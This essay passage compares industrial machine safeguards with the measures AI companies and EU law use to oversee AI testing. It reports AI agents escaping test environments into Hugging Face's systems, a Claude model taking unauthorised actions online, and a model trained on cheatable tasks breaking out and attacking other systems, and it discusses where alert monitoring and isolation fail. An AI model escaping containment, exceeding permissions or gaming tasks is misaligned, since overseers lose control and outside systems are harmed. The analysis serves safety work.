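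If operators have a motive to defeat a safeguard, the designer tries to remove it. For example, a lathe can have a set-up mode in which it turns slowly with the door open, but only while the operator holds down a button. The operator can then watch the tool meet the metal without disabling the door switch. If some motive remains, the designer makes the safeguard harder to defeat. The designer can put the switch out of reach, or code its key so that a spare from another machine will not work. The control system can also check for a door that never seems to open.

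This method addresses the reasons German machine operators gave for bypassing guards, but the evidence that it works is indirect. An edition of the standard that included it appeared in 2013, between the two German surveys, and the second survey's estimate of bypassing was lower. But the surveys asked different questions, and many factories still use machines that predate the standard. A fair test would compare machines with and without a safe set-up mode, doing the same work.

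### The order of preference

OSHA's preference for guards over warnings and procedures is part of a longer order that safety engineers generally follow. For a power press, it looks like this:

1. Remove the hazard. A machine feeds the metal, so nobody's hands go near the die.
2. Make the dangerous act impossible. An interlocked guard keeps the press from running while it is open.
3. Warn. A light or buzzer signals that the ram is about to fall.
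4. Rely on procedure. A rule tells the worker to keep hands clear.

The last two measures need the worker's attention at the moment of danger. A procedure gives no signal, so the worker has to remember it on every stroke. Someone who makes 5,000 strokes a shift and forgets the procedure once in 10,000 strokes will break it every other shift on average. People can check a guard at a quiet time, and one inspection covers many strokes.

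The hospital trials all test measures from the bottom half of this list, since alarms are warnings and checklists are procedures. This helps explain why the results depend so much on how staff use them. The evidence for the top half comes mostly from unplanned comparisons, such as the one between the Therac-20 and the Therac-25. Interlocks on the Therac-20 stopped the error that killed patients on the Therac-25.

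### Measures for AI

AI companies and European lawmakers have chosen measures from several levels of this order. The table shows which of the five ways of losing protection each measure mainly addresses.

| Measure | What it mainly addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rapid alerts and pauses | Overriding a warning | The company's own review of the July breach |
| Anthropic's rules for outside testers | Decay | No published trial of the rules |
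| Embedded outside evaluators | Overriding and decay | None yet |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Over-reliance | None yet for the duty itself |

None of these measures deals directly with risk compensation. A company that trusts its new alerts may run longer or more dangerous tests, as the managers Sagan describes did when they fitted a second safety device.

Under OpenAI's plan, staff are expected to pause an activity unless they can establish conclusively, within 30 minutes of being notified, that the alert is false. In June 2026, staff on call saw an alert and advised that the test could continue. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If both targets are met, a dangerous test should run for no more than about an hour after detection, whereas the agents were inside Hugging Face's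 systems for parts of three days.

The weak point is the person who decides whether an alert is false. If most alerts are false, clearing them could become a habit, as it did for doctors who overrode drug warnings without reading them. The claim that OpenAI's monitoring would have caught the July breach is little evidence of how tired staff will respond after many alerts. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert. This would work more like an interlock than a warning, but OpenAI had not finished building it when it published the plan.

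Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff who reviewed the company's training tasks sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. It also reports that the company's cybersecurity tests had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment.

Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow several rules:

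- Keep the test environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation begins.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that each task can be solved, because agents with impossible tasks tend to look for ways around the limits.
- Give the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims that may turn out to be false ("You do not have internet access").
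- Monitor the model throughout, and end the exercise if it goes outside the permitted limits.

The first rule deals with the open connection behind Anthropic's July incidents, but it is still a procedure that someone could mark "verified" without checking, as in the operating theatre. It also cannot cover tests that need the internet. In one such test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. For these cases, Anthropic says it will work with the testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its permissions.

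The best experimental evidence is on a related measure, removing flawed tasks from training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that a model could cheat on. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It had not behaved nearly as badly before this training, which is good evidence that flawed tasks can cause this behaviour. The comparison does not show how much safer a model becomes when a company removes most of the flawed tasks but misses a few. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged over 10% of the tasks for problems, which suggests that some had decayed or been faulty from the start.

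Embedded evaluators are outsiders who would work inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. An outsider has less reason than the staff to keep a test on schedule. But to change the decision of 27 June, an evaluator would have needed to see the alert and have the power to stop the test, or at least to make someone senior answer an objection. Staff might also check less carefully because an evaluator is there, as Sagan warned about extra guards.

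Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems the law classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medical care. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output, disregard that output and stop the systems. The duty does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

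Awareness may not be enough. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who knew the limits of the automated tests still missed most of the hidden defects, though seeing how their earlier solutions had turned out may have helped. A company that wants to meet the purpose of Article 14 might therefore do more by regularly inserting known errors into the work and telling overseers which ones they missed than by warning them about over-reliance. Airport security scanners test staff in a similar way by showing them images of weapons that aren't there.

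### More layers, simpler systems or none

Robinson wants more layers of redundancy, whereas Leveson would look first for a simpler design. OpenAI and Anthropic are doing some of both. OpenAI is adding redundancy by putting two separate network barriers around its riskiest tests. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that its test environments depend on, because agents had escaped through one of them. Anthropic has retired some shared services and old configurations, and it traced several faults in its training system to messy code that had accumulated.

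OpenAI's breach supports Leveson's order of work. A second barrier adds little if both barriers let the same service through, because that service can then cause both to fail. Removing the service, or limiting what it can do, makes each remaining barrier more effective. Once that is done, Robinson's extra layers are a sensible protection against undiscovered faults, like those OpenAI's agents exploited.

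Better safeguards lower the chance of a catastrophe without limiting its size, so they leave open Perrow's question of whether some systems should be built at all. For a breach like the one at Hugging Face, more layers of protection and simpler design look adequate, since the companies could close the holes and replace the stolen passwords. Perrow's option of not building the system becomes much more attractive if the first serious failure of a future system could not be undone.

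### Whether established engineering suits AI

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued on Twitter in 2021 that AI developers would succeed if they adopted the safety practices of other engineering fields. He said people worried about human extinction had refused to do this, and called their refusal "one of the dumbest mistakes" such a group had made. In 2022 he imagined a specification, hundreds of pages long, of how an AI system should behave in each area of use and how much error to accept.

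Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that his former colleagues built equipment that had to work the first time, including a sensor for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what the sensor had to measure, how often and with how much error. They could predict its behaviour from its parts, and they tested whether its measurements matched their predictions.

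Byrnes argues that nobody can write such a specification for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could, for instance, found and run an innovative company by itself. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, no document could have told him how to run a cloud computing business, because the idea did not yet exist. AGI would be valuable because it could develop new ideas like this one, and nobody can specify that work in advance.

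Another approach is to list what the system must not do, but as Byrnes argues, a longer list does not motivate the system to obey it. He says a capable system held to the letter of the list will find loopholes, however long the list is. He also says that if the system reliably followed the spirit of the rules, one line telling it not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages. This second claim goes too far, because even well-meaning people need to be told where a particular limit lies, as the case of the user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" shows.

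Byrnes thinks the engineers' methods are the minimum for any system that has to work the first time in a new situation, but that AI developers are nowhere near being able to apply them. The specification would probably have to describe the system's motives instead of its actions, and he says he does not know how to write or test such a specification.

Some commenters on Byrnes's essay thought he had set the wrong standard. One suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes answered that a car can be that reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. Another commenter recommended Leveson's methods, in which engineers specify the outcomes they want to prevent and the conditions that make them possible, without specifying everything the system does. For example, an engineer who wants to keep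 a device from being struck by lightning can make sure it is never outside in a thunderstorm.

Leveson's approach fits the incidents of 2026 well. Nobody could have predicted what the agents would try, but staff can check before each run that a test has no route to the internet, which is an ordinary engineering requirement. Achiam's view is therefore sound for the environment around a model, and companies could apply much more of it now. Byrnes's objection is strongest for systems that customers want to use outside controlled environments, where the developer cannot list the dangerous conditions in advance and has to trust the system to handle them.
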